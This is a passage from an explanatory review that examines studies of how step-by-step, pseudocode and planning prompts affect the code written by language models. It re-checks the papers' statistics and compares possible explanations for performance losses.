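The scores of the instruction-tuned models are more credible. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists HumanEval scores of 70.7% for the instruction-tuned 1.5B Qwen model and 88.4% for the 7B one, fairly close to the 64.6% and 84.1% that Ghoshal and colleagues measured. The loss at 1.5B therefore starts from a normal level of performance and is good evidence that the comment can harm a small instruction-tuned model. The claim that instruction tuning reverses the effect of reasoning is weaker, because it also depends on the doubtful gains. *Lost in the Flow with Code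 Talkers* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder and found that the instruction-tuned models tended to benefit more from structured guidance in natural language. That guidance is more specific than a request to think, but the result is another reason not to assume that instruction tuning makes written reasoning harmful.

### What the layer probes show

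Ghoshal and colleagues also looked for the effect of the comment inside the models. A language model processes its context in a stack of layers, 28 in the small Qwen models and 24 in the DeepSeek ones. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations h at the last token of the prompt to estimate whether the prompt contains the step-by-step comment:

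P(comment | h) = σ(W · h + b)

Here W and b are the values the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. In all four small models, the probes were more than 90% accurate within the first four layers and reached 100% in the first 10–15% of the layers. Ghoshal and colleagues conclude that every model detects the request early and that its training determines what it does next.

The high accuracy is expected, because the comment was the same string every time. A probe only has to detect that string, which it can do even if the model hasn't represented a request to reason. The paper suggests that the models recognize the comment's syntax and formatting. The probes worked equally well in models whose scores rose, fell or stayed about the same, so they don't explain why the scores changed differently.

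The reported accuracy may also be too high. According to the appendix, the researchers trained these probes on all HumanEval and MBPP problems, and the appendix describes no separate test set. Counting each problem with and without the comment, that makes 1,328 prompts, which is fewer than the number of activations per token in a layer (1,536 in Qwen and 2,048 in DeepSeek). With more activations than examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

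### Results on larger models

If only small models suffered, the instruction would be harmless for most users. Jin and colleagues tested the bare sentence "Let's think step by step" on six models of very different sizes. These are the averages over six Python benchmarks:

| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6% | 44.7% | +1.1 |
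| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.7% | 46.5% | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8% | 55.1% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9% | 52.3% | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0% | 54.3% | −5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 59.1% | −0.7 |

The paper reports a loss for every model because its averages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are in the wrong columns. The scores on the individual benchmarks show a small gain for these two models.

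The largest model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had the largest drop, and more than half of it came from BigCodeBench. The percentages are consistent with a subset of 148 tasks, of which the model solved 47 with the plain prompt and 21 with the step-by-step one. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the model solved no task with both prompts, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.002, and any overlap would make the p-value smaller.

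However, Qwen3-Coder-30B also fell from exactly 47 tasks to 21, and the two models' HumanEval scores with the step-by-step prompt were identical too. These matches could be a coincidence, or a fault in extracting the programs could have affected both models. Jin and colleagues inspected outputs by hand and attribute the drop to faulty reasoning, but they don't report how many answers contained no usable program.

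The loss did not recur in their second experiment, which used versions of HumanEval tasks in twelve programming languages. The sentence raised Qwen3-Coder-480B's average from 77.4% to 79.6%. The six models gained an average of 0.5 points, less than the 1.17 points given in the paper's text. Results varied widely by language. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained 11.3 points in C# and lost 17.5 in PHP, but the percentages are consistent with only 80 tasks per language, so each task would count for 1.25 points.

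Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, made a related comparison on 298 BigCodeBench tasks and on MHPP, a set of 210 Python problems that are harder than HumanEval's. Their chain-of-thought prompt demands a section of pseudocode before the program, and the other prompt forbids any explanation. The contrast is therefore stronger than between a plain prompt and one with an added sentence. The researchers also altered the wording of the task descriptions in other runs, but these results are for the original descriptions:

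| Model | Benchmark | Pass@1, no explanation → pseudocode | Pass@10, no explanation → pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | MHPP | 17.1% → 8.1% | 31.4% → 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MHPP | 25.2% → 21.4% | 35.7% → 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench | 7.4% → 10.4% | 11.1% → 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MHPP | 26.2% → 27.6% | 36.2% → 43.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | MHPP | 21.9% → 17.6% | 47.1% → 39.5% |
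| GPT-5 nano | BigCodeBench | 8.1% → 6.7% | 22.1% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | MHPP | 55.2% → 49.0% | |

The open models in the table ran at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers drew ten programs per task, but every pass@1 score corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which suggests that they used only one of the ten. If so, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's gain in pass@1 is three tasks, too few to mean much. CodeLlama-13B's drop from 36 tasks to 17 would be statistically significant on its own, however many tasks it solved with both prompts. But at a temperature of 1.0, CodeLlama solved 22 tasks without pseudocode and 21 with it, so the loss depends on the sampling settings.

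DeepSeek-Coder improved on BigCodeBench at both temperatures but did slightly worse on MHPP. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, pseudocode helped much more when only one of ten programs had to be correct. This would happen if reasoning made the ten programs more varied.

Small changes in wording had effects of a similar size. Liu and colleagues added a note to both prompts that the description might contain typing errors or paraphrases, although the descriptions were intact. With the note, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on MHPP without pseudocode rose from 26.2% to 32.4%. Its score with pseudocode was 31.0%, so the small advantage of reasoning disappeared. They suggest that reasoning had partly made up for an unclear prompt. Chance could also have contributed, because the model generated only one program per task.

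Liu and colleagues tested for a consistent difference between the two prompts across all their configurations and got a p-value of 0.705. They still say they reject the hypothesis of no difference, because the effect varied between models. Their test can't support that conclusion. It checks whether one prompt tends to be better overall, so gains on some models cancel losses on others. To show that the effect really varies, they would need to test the differences between models directly.

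### Where the instruction helps and where it harms

Yu and colleagues give the clearest evidence of a benefit. They extended HumanEval and MBPP into HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, where the model must solve the original problem and then use its own function to solve a harder one. With greedy decoding, a chain-of-thought prompt raised scores on HumanEval Pro from 75.0% to 78.0% for GPT-4o, 73.8% to 74.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5, 70.1% to 72.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 65.9% to 71.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On MBPP Pro, no score changed by more than 0.3 points.

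GPT-4o's programs failed fewer tests and used fewer undefined names. Working out how two functions fit together may have helped with both. But the gains are net differences of five, one, three and nine tasks, and only the 7B model's gain of nine could be significant in an exact McNemar test.

That model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, appears in all four experiments, which makes it possible to compare tasks while the model stays the same:

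| Benchmark | Experiment | Without reasoning request | With reasoning request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Jin and colleagues | 57.2% | 50.6% |
| BigCodeBench, 148 tasks | Jin and colleagues | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| HumanEval | Ghoshal and colleagues | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| HumanEval | Jin and colleagues | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| MBPP Pro | Yu and colleagues | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| HumanEval Pro | Yu and colleagues | 65.9% | 71.3% |
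| MHPP | Liu and colleagues | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| MHPP | Jin and colleagues | 8.6% | 21.9% |

The results fit the idea that written steps help when the parts of a program depend on one another and can hurt performance on short tasks. The last row is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because much of its 13-point gain may come from a poor baseline, as with the base models. Jin and colleagues' plain prompt scored 8.6% on MHPP, a third of what Liu and colleagues measured for the same model.

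Model size predicts whether step-by-step prompting does harm less reliably than Ghoshal and colleagues' results suggest. They found harm only in a 1.5B model, with no significant loss in the instruction-tuned 7B and 14B models of the same family. But the bare sentence also coincided with large losses for Qwen3-Coder at 30B and 480B on the BigCodeBench subset, and a request for pseudocode coincided with a large loss for CodeLlama-13B on MHPP.

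Asking GPT-5 to think step by step made little difference on average. Its score rose 4.3 points on MHPP and fell 5.9 on CodeHarmony, a set of 153 tasks written by language models. GPT-5 nano and mini did worse when they had to write pseudocode, but the published totals are not enough to tell whether the losses exceed chance. The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025.

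## Why written reasoning can lead to worse code

Truncation explains only part of the harm that step-by-step prompts can do, and researchers have offered five explanations for the rest. Several could be true at once, but they suggest different remedies. For example, a model that loses track of the requirements may only need to reread them, but a model that reasons badly needs to reason better.

### Wrong reasoning, or code that departs from it

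The simplest explanation is that the model makes a mistake in its reasoning and then repeats it in the code. Alternatively, the reasoning is right but the model fails to implement it correctly. If mistaken reasoning is the cause, programs should fail far more often after flawed reasoning than after sound reasoning, and correcting the reasoning should fix many of the failures.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, examined 1,023 programs from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 functions from open-source Python projects (the CoderEval benchmark) and 111 requests for new features from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues. Human annotators judged the reasoning behind the programs:

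| | Code passes | Code fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 185 | 56 |
| **Flawed reasoning** | 25 | 757 |

The code failed in 56 of the 241 cases with sound reasoning, or 23.2%. The paper's text gives 18.5%, which doesn't match its counts. The failure rate was 6.6% on CoderEval but 74.6% on SWE-bench, where a new feature can require changes in several files and a model can make many mistakes even with a sound outline. Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 (11.9%) came with flawed reasoning.

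The annotators also sorted the problems they found by cause. The shares below are approximate because they combine the paper's percentages for groups and subgroups. About 6% of cases fall in neither group.

| Cause | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt lacks context | The task is to check for a C module, but the prompt doesn't name it. | 30% |
| The prompt is unclear | The task is to remove a path separator from the end of a string. The model removes two where the tests expect it to remove one. | 24% |
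| The reasoning misses an implicit requirement | It doesn't cover a boundary case or an exception. | 24% |
| The reasoning contradicts or omits an explicit requirement | It changes a path pattern that should stay as it is. | 14% |
| The plan has redundant or badly ordered steps | It adds a message feature to a class that would already inherit it. | 2% |

The first two causes lie in the prompt. A plain prompt would lack the same information, so more than half of these problems can't explain why asking for reasoning makes code worse. The paper also doesn't clearly separate implicit from explicit requirements. Its example of a missed implicit requirement is a plan with no step for creating folders, although the prompt asks for them.

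The strong link between flawed reasoning and failing code doesn't prove that one causes the other. A model that misunderstands a task will probably reason badly about it, but it would probably also write bad code without reasoning. The study has no runs without reasoning for comparison. The annotators could also see the reference solution and the error messages. For DeepSeek-R1 on CoderEval, they judged the reasoning sound for all 70 passing programs and flawed for all 160 failing ones. This perfect match suggests the test results influenced their judgment.

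Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing causation by having each model correct its flawed reasoning and then write new code. When they described the error in detail, 7.4% of Gemini's programs on CoderEval passed, 4.4% of DeepSeek-R1's and 3.9% of o1's. The best result on SWE-bench was 2.8%. These rates look very low, but Zhang and colleagues don't report what they are percentages of. The CoderEval figures fit percentages of all 230 tasks in the benchmark, in which case Gemini's 7.4% would be 17 programs. The experiment covered only errors in the reasoning itself, which account for about 50 of Gemini's failures, so the repair may have worked a third of the time. But when they told Gemini only that its reasoning had problems, 5.2% passed, which would be 12 programs. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from a second attempt.

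There is better evidence that models fail to carry out sound plans. Jin and colleagues gave the same plans, written by GPT-5 mini, to a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and inspected the 174 cases in which only one of the two succeeded. Both models had the same plan, so a bad plan can't explain these differences. In 107 cases, the failing model mishandled a type, an index or a boundary. In another 37, the code didn't match the plan, for example because of a missing import or inconsistent variable names, and the smaller model was at fault in 32 of these. Larger models made such mistakes too; for example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B called `math.gcd()` without importing `math`. But a model can also forget an import when it has no plan, so these cases don't show that the plan did any harm.

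### Reasoning that adds no usable information

Jin and colleagues describe reasoning as a channel that carries information from the task to the program. They express its value as conditional mutual information:

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

X is the task, C the reasoning and Y the code. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the task description leaves two equally likely programs, H(Y | X) is one bit. Reasoning removes that bit if it settles the choice, but not if it only repeats the description. On this account, reasoning should help most where the description leaves much uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also use the account to explain why reasoning can do harm. They argue that poor reasoning can make H(Y | X, C), the uncertainty given both the task and the reasoning, larger than H(Y | X).

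A single misleading reasoning text can increase uncertainty about which program is correct, but the average over all possible texts can't, because conditional mutual information is never negative. Suppose program A is correct with probability 0.9 and program B with probability 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. One reasoning text in five leaves the two programs equally likely to be correct, which raises the uncertainty to one bit. For the probability of A to average 0.9, the other four texts must make A certain. The average uncertainty is then 0.2 bits, so the reasoning reduces uncertainty by 0.27 bits on average.

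Harm must therefore come from errors in the reasoning that the model writes or from the way it uses that reasoning. The standard definitions give the effect on a real model:

gain = I(Y; C | X) − (D_with − D_without)

The gain is the change in the average log-probability that the model assigns to the correct program. D measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, with and without the reasoning. For a perfect model, D is zero in both cases and the gain equals the mutual information, as the paper notes. For a real model, the gain is negative if reasoning increases D by more than the mutual information.

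When a model writes its own reasoning C, the mutual information between C and the correct program, given the description X, is zero. The model sees only X when it writes C, so C can't contain anything about the correct program that X and the model's training don't already determine. The reasoning can still help by spelling out consequences of the description that the model would miss if it wrote the code directly. This benefit comes from extra computation and appears only in the formula's two distances.

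The paper also uses Y for the program that the model actually writes. Mutual information then measures how strongly the code depends on the reasoning, so a model that faithfully implements wrong plans would score high. Mutual information does not distinguish helpful from harmful reasoning under either meaning of Y.

Jin and colleagues don't measure mutual information. They use pass rates and token counts as proxies, and their most useful experiment compares two writers of reasoning. A small model fine-tuned for the purpose (7B) and GPT-5 mini filled in the same kind of template, and six other models then wrote code from the results in twelve programming languages. These are the pass@1 scores:

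| Model writing the code | No reasoning | Reasoning from the 7B model | Reasoning from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.2% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2% | 60.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 71.4% | 69.3% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 74.7% | 70.8% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 77.4% | 77.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Average | 71.4% | 69.2% | 76.6% |

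The paper reports average changes of −2.77 and +4.73 points. Most of its rows for statically typed languages contain averages for all twelve languages, so the reported averages count the dynamically typed languages twice. Counting each language once gives −2.2 and +5.2.

The 7B model's reasoning lowered the scores of five of the six models, while GPT-5 mini's raised the scores of all except GPT-5. This suggests that reasoning helps when its writer is better at the task than the model that writes the code. The results also support the idea that models follow bad reasoning instead of ignoring it. However, GPT-5 mini's texts were much longer (380 tokens on average, against 150), so they may have contained more of the solution. The experiment also didn't test models using their own reasoning, as they must when they think step by step.

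A more direct test would compare the probability that a model assigns to a known correct program with and without the reasoning. This is possible with any open model.

### Details that get lost in long text

A request for code often contains exact details, such as a file format or a list of features. Long reasoning might put so much text between these details and the code that the model overlooks some of them, or it might introduce general programming habits that override them. In either case, the programs should run but omit or contradict some of what was requested. If the amount of intervening text is the problem, omissions should increase with the length of the reasoning, and repeating the requirements just before the code should help.

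Lei, Che and colleagues (2026), in *WebCompass*, provide the main evidence on distance. Their benchmark includes 326 tasks in which a model builds a website from a design document, screenshots or a video. An AI agent opens each site in a browser and scores it against a checklist. The researchers compared two Qwen3-VL models, each in an Instruct variant and a Thinking variant, which writes a reasoning trace first. The scores are out of 100:

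| Model, Instruct → Thinking | Site runs | Site meets the specification | Design quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.3 → 63.9 | 42.1 → 35.0 | 47.1 → 45.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 41.8 → 47.4 | 20.8 → 20.9 | 29.3 → 37.5 |

The Thinking variant of the 235B model built sites that ran slightly more often but met less of the specification, and it left out required features more often. Lei and colleagues interpret these measurements as the result of "attention dilution". They say the larger model's longer reasoning pushes the specification far away from the code, while the 30B model's shorter reasoning keeps it close. But they don't report how long the reasoning was or show that sites with longer reasoning lack more features, and they didn't try repeating the specification.

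The two variants also differ in their training, so the Thinking variant may be worse at some web tasks for reasons unrelated to the trace. When the task was to edit an existing site, the 235B model's score for changing the right places fell from 27.7 to 22.2. The paper calls the differences on editing minor, but this drop is proportionally larger than the one in meeting the specification.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IndustryCode*, compared similar pairs on problems from fields such as finance, aerospace and chemical engineering. The benchmark divides 125 large problems into 579 smaller ones in Python, C++, MATLAB and Stata, a language for statistics. They report that thinking raised accuracy on the smaller problems by an average of 4.70 points, but this average includes only the four models that improved. When Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-Max, which got worse, are included, the average gain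 is 0.5 points.

Even that small gain depends on Stata. The overall score gives each language equal weight, although the Stata results are consistent with only six problems. One more solved Stata problem therefore adds about four points to the overall score. Without Stata, the thinking variants did worse on average:

| Model, standard → thinking | Python | C++ | MATLAB | Change in the mean, points |
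|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 40.3% → 50.3% | 44.4% → 46.3% | 45.0% → 41.4% | +2.8 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 45.5% → 53.4% | 51.2% → 54.3% | 67.1% → 59.3% | +1.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.6% → 42.4% | 48.1% → 51.2% | 51.4% → 54.2% | +0.2 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 38.4% → 44.5% | 12.9% → 17.3% | 46.4% → 15.7% | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 56.6% → 38.2% | 70.4% → 59.9% | 46.4% → 49.3% | −8.7 |
| Kimi-k2 | 48.7% → 51.8% | 54.3% → 25.3% | 50.7% → 40.0% | −12.2 |

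Zeng and colleagues also classified the failures. With thinking, reasoning errors made up a smaller share and "context confusion" a larger one. In context confusion, the model mixes its reasoning with the final code, so the answer has the wrong form. This is different from forgetting a requirement, and a stricter output format or better code extraction might fix it. The shares are hard to interpret because a fall in one raises the others even if their counts stay the same. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leads models to write needlessly complicated programs, but they don't report a measure of complexity.

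The path pattern in the table of causes is an example of a general habit overriding a local requirement. The task description shows that `pp:root/somedir` is already a pattern and should stay unchanged. In its reasoning, the model adopted the common rule that a pattern contains a special character such as `*`, so it treated the string as an ordinary path and added `/**`. Neither study counts how often such overrides happen, and the model might have made the same mistake without writing any reasoning.

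### Fragile chains of reasoning

Each step of reasoning depends on the earlier ones, so a small change near the beginning could alter everything that follows. If this is why reasoning leads to worse code, minor changes to a task description should affect scores more when the model reasons before writing code.

Liu and colleagues tested this by altering task descriptions in seven ways while leaving the function headers intact. They used the same pseudocode and no-explanation prompts as before, with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They expressed the effect as a share of the original score, so a fall from 25% to 20% counts as 20%:

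| Alteration | Example | Change without explanation | Change with pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped capitals | Input → iNpUt | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| Swapped letters | function → fucntion | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Replaced letters | number → numver | 14.5% | 19.7% |
| Added synonyms | sort → sort and arrange | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Substituted synonyms | find → locate | 16.3% | about 8% |
| Changed word forms | returns → returned | 10.1% | 22.1% |
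| Translation into another language and back | | 10.3% | 6.4% |

The paper lists 8028 for substituted synonyms with pseudocode, but the ranking beside it implies a value of about 8. Using 8, the average change is 12.7% without explanation and 13.4% with pseudocode, so the models were hardly more sensitive to prompt changes overall when they reasoned in pseudocode. Pseudocode seems to have made them more sensitive to typing errors and word forms but less sensitive to paraphrases.

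Even this pattern is uncertain. The averages ignore whether an alteration raises or lowers the score. Chance also has a large effect when scores are low. DeepSeek-Coder solved only 22 of the 298 BigCodeBench tasks without explanation, so a difference of two tasks changes its score by 9%. The difference between the two prompts was statistically significant in three of four combinations of model and benchmark, but the paper doesn't report which prompt was more stable in each.

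Randomness in picking tokens is another kind of disturbance. On MHPP, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 improved the effect of pseudocode on pass@1 for all three open models in the published tables. CodeLlama-13B's loss nearly vanished, DeepSeek-Coder's shrank from 3.8 points to 0.9, and Qwen's gain grew from 1.4 points to 4.2. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning chains were fragile, because the higher temperature should then harm them more than direct code.

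Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of instability while the models were writing. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens seem plausible. Failed programs had slightly lower entropy in their first 30–40% of tokens, the opposite of what we would expect if early uncertainty led to failure, but the correlations were weak and not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that early uncertainty is associated with failure. A combination of several uncertainty measures separated failures from successes somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.66–0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

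The paper's theory is that chains break at three "structural anchors": the start of the code block, the first mention in the reasoning of a name that the code later uses at least twice, and the first keyword in the code, such as `def` or `for`. The first and third are usually close together because most of these programs begin with a function definition or a few imports. When models wrote code without explanation, uncertainty first rose sharply within the first tenth of the answer, while with pseudocode this often happened later. But the code also starts later when pseudocode comes first, so the shift doesn't show that reasoning changes where a model becomes uncertain.

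None of the seven alterations significantly changed the distance between this first rise and the anchors. The paper presents this stability as support for its anchors, although arbitrary points in the text might be just as stable. It also sorts altered chains into three types: longer, shorter, or split between competing interpretations. The type was very weakly related to whether the program passed, with a Cramér's V of 0.094 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The low p-value (p = 0.000002) mostly reflects the large sample of about 2,900 programs.

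The paper's main example doesn't show harm either, because the programs written before and after the alteration both look wrong. In a scheduling task, flipped capitals made Qwen replace a priority queue with a simulation of time. As printed, the first program ignores when tasks start, and the second runs forever because it never removes finished tasks from its list.

Liu and colleagues extend the theory to security, but with even weaker evidence. A static analyzer reported 26 problems in about 16,700 programs written with pseudocode and 13 in about 16,800 written without explanation. Ten of the 26 came from a single type of alteration, changing word forms.

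### Tasks that need little reasoning

The last explanation is that reasoning adds risk on every task but helps only on hard ones. Suppose a model writes ten reasoning steps, gets each right with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake. All ten steps are then right in only about 90% of attempts. Reasoning would therefore hurt on a task the model solves directly 95% of the time, but it could help considerably on one the model solves directly only 40% of the time. The assumption that models rarely recover has some support, since only 25 of the 782 flawed chains in the annotated sample led to passing code.

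This explanation predicts losses on easy benchmarks and smaller losses or gains on hard ones. The results of Jin and colleagues for the bare sentence "Let's think step by step" allow a rough check. The last column leaves out the two Qwen3-Coder models because of their suspicious matching scores:

| Benchmark | Average with plain prompt, six models | Change, six models | Change without Qwen3-Coder |
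|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 86.3% | −2.3 points | 0.0 |
| CodeHarmony | 67.3% | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| MBPP | 56.6% | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| OpenEval | 47.6% | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| MHPP | 39.0% | +1.1 | +4.5 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.1% | −5.3 | +0.8 |

When all six models are included, the largest loss is on the hardest benchmark, which contradicts the prediction. Without the Qwen3-Coder models, the only gains are on the two hardest benchmarks, which fits the prediction better. But much of the gain on MHPP comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose baseline is suspiciously low. A low score also doesn't prove that a task needs reasoning. Many BigCodeBench tasks depend on knowing how to call particular libraries, and a model can't deduce the name of a function it doesn't know.

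*IndustryCode* shows the same limitation. Zeng and colleagues classified 32.8% of failures as syntax errors, 30.2% as misunderstandings of the question, 19.6% as hallucinations (such as calls to functions that don't exist) and only 8.4% as reasoning failures. Reasoning may prevent some misunderstandings, but it's unlikely to supply missing knowledge of a specialized language.

Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning might instead help mainly when instructions are unclear, based on prompts with and without a note about typing errors. At a temperature of 1.0, pseudocode raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass@10 on MHPP by 8.6 points without the note but lowered it by 0.9 points with the note. However, the note contains no information about what the program should do, so it's unclear why it would reduce the need for reasoning. A better test would have people rate how many dependent steps each task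 requires, then run the same model on all the tasks with and without a request to reason.

### Which explanation fits which result

| Result | Explanation that fits best | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The step-by-step comment costs the instruction-tuned 1.5B Qwen model 15.2 points on HumanEval. | Wrong reasoning on tasks that need little of it, plus truncation | Nobody judged the reasoning. |
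| Qwen3-Coder at 30B and 480B solves 21 BigCodeBench tasks instead of 47. | Wrong reasoning | A fault in extracting the programs could also explain it. |
| Reasoning from a 7B model lowers scores, while reasoning from GPT-5 mini raises most of them. | Models follow the reasoning they are given, good or bad | The better reasoning was also longer. |
| Smaller models fail with plans that larger models can use. | Code departs from sound reasoning | The same mistakes might occur without a plan. |
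| The Thinking variant of Qwen3-VL-235B leaves out more required features. | Details get lost in long text | The variants differ in training, and the 30B model shows no such loss. |
| The thinking variants of Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-Max score lower on *IndustryCode*. | The model mixes its reasoning with the final code | The error shares don't show how much of the loss this caused. |
| CodeLlama-13B loses 9.0 points on MHPP at a temperature of 0.5 but only 0.5 at 1.0. | None of the five | Chance or the sampling settings may be responsible. |
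| Altered descriptions change scores by similar amounts with and without pseudocode. | None; this counts against fragile chains | The measure ignores whether scores rose or fell. |
| The step-by-step sentence leaves Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score almost unchanged, but a reasoning request adds 5.4 points on HumanEval Pro. | Reasoning helps when a task has dependent steps | The results come from different experiments with different prompts. |

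## Giving the model a plan or a reasoning template

In two methods from 2023, self-planning and structured chain-of-thought, the model writes a structured plan instead of reasoning freely. It then writes code that follows the plan in response to a second request.

### How the two methods work

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, introduced self-planning because they thought ordinary chains of thought were too detailed. A complete solution in English, they argued, is about as hard to get right as the code itself, so a plan should only break the task into parts. The method works like this:

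1. The user writes short plans for a few example tasks, usually eight.
2. The model reads these examples and the new task, and writes a plan of its own. Each step is a brief instruction for one subtask that is easy to code. "Check if a number is prime" is a good step, but an account of which divisors to try is too detailed.
3. The user adds the plan to the task, and the model writes the code.

Structured chain-of-thought is meant for cases where a flat list of steps can be ambiguous. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two nested loops followed by the step "Divide the result by K". The list doesn't show where either loop ends, so the code could divide once or on every pass. The paper's template therefore starts with the input and output and builds the rest from sequences, branches and loops.

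Suppose the website with the upload folder also needs a function `total_size(names)`, which adds up the sizes of the files a user names and skips any that don't exist. A plan in this form could be:

```
Input: names: list of str
Output: total: int
1: Set total to 0
2: for each name in names do
3:     if the upload folder has a file called name then
4:         Add the size of the file to total
5: return total
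```

Lines 2 to 4 are a loop, lines 3 and 4 inside it are a branch, and lines 1, 2 and 5 are a sequence. The indentation shows that the function returns only after going through all the names.

The second request tells the model to check the plan and warns that it "may contain errors". Li and colleagues point out that a programmer can correct the plan between the two requests.

### The original results

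Both papers tested their method on HumanEval with OpenAI models of the time, and the pass@1 scores are remarkably similar:

| Prompt | Self-planning paper, Codex | Structured chain-of-thought paper, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.1% | 49.7% |
| Few-shot | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| Chain of thought with examples | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| The paper's own method | 60.3% | 60.6% |

Both methods also use worked examples, so the few-shot prompt is a fairer baseline than the plain prompt. The gains over it are about 8 points.

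Self-planning's advantage nearly vanished under stricter testing. On a version of HumanEval with over 100 extra tests per task, it scored 46.2%, against 44.2% for the few-shot prompt and 45.5% for the chain of thought. Jiang and colleagues excluded the eight tasks used as examples, leaving 156, so self-planning solved three more tasks than the few-shot prompt and one more than the chain of thought.

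The structured method had the advantage of writing code from each plan at a temperature of 0. The other prompts ran at 0.8, and a higher temperature tends to lower pass@1. A better comparison is with a variant that kept the two requests and the input and output lines but used free-form steps. It scored 55.7%, so the sequences, branches and loops seem to have added about 5 points. Plans in pseudocode scored 55.2%. Li and colleagues think pseudocode commits the model to details too early.

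### Five strategies on six models

Jin and colleagues tested both methods on newer models in December 2025. They compared them with a plain prompt, the bare sentence "Let's think step by step", and long free-form reasoning. The models that wrote the code didn't write their own plans. GPT-5 mini wrote both kinds of plan after seeing three examples, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning. These are the average pass@1 scores on six Python benchmarks, with the paper's misplaced averages for two models corrected:

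| Model writing the code | Plain | Step by step | Self-planning | Structured chain-of-thought | Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.7% | 46.5% | 55.2% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8% | 55.1% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9% | 52.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0% | 54.3% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
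| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 60.1% | 61.3% |

Self-planning raised the scores of all six models, including the four whose scores the bare sentence had lowered. The paper reports an average gain of roughly 5–12% from outside reasoning, but the average gains calculated from its scores are 3.9 points for self-planning, 2.8 for structured chain-of-thought and 4.7 for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

Most of the gain from plans comes from one benchmark, MHPP, where self-planning added an average of 17.9 points and even GPT-5 rose from 57.1% to 68.1%. On the other five benchmarks, self-planning added 1.1 points and structured chain-of-thought added 0.1. Without MHPP, self-planning does slightly worse than the plain prompt for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B and GPT-5. MHPP's problem descriptions are long, averaging about 168 words, so a plan that sorts out the requirements may help more there.

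Structured chain-of-thought did worst on BigCodeBench, where it lowered the scores of five models. Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 31.8% to 22.3%. The template has places for inputs, outputs and control flow but none for library calls, which many of these tasks depend on. That could explain the losses, although self-planning also has no place for library calls and changed the average by less than a point.

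The plans took 200 to 700 tokens per problem, while DeepSeek-R1's reasoning took 2,000 to 7,000. The long reasoning scored only 0.8 points higher than self-planning on average, but more than 3 points higher for each of the two weakest models.

### Differences between programming languages

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison on HumanEval tasks in twelve languages. The table shows averages over the six models. A statically typed language fixes each variable's type before the program runs, unlike a dynamically typed one.

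| Language | Typing | Plain | Self-planning | Structured chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C# | Static | 67.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Go | Static | 60.4% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
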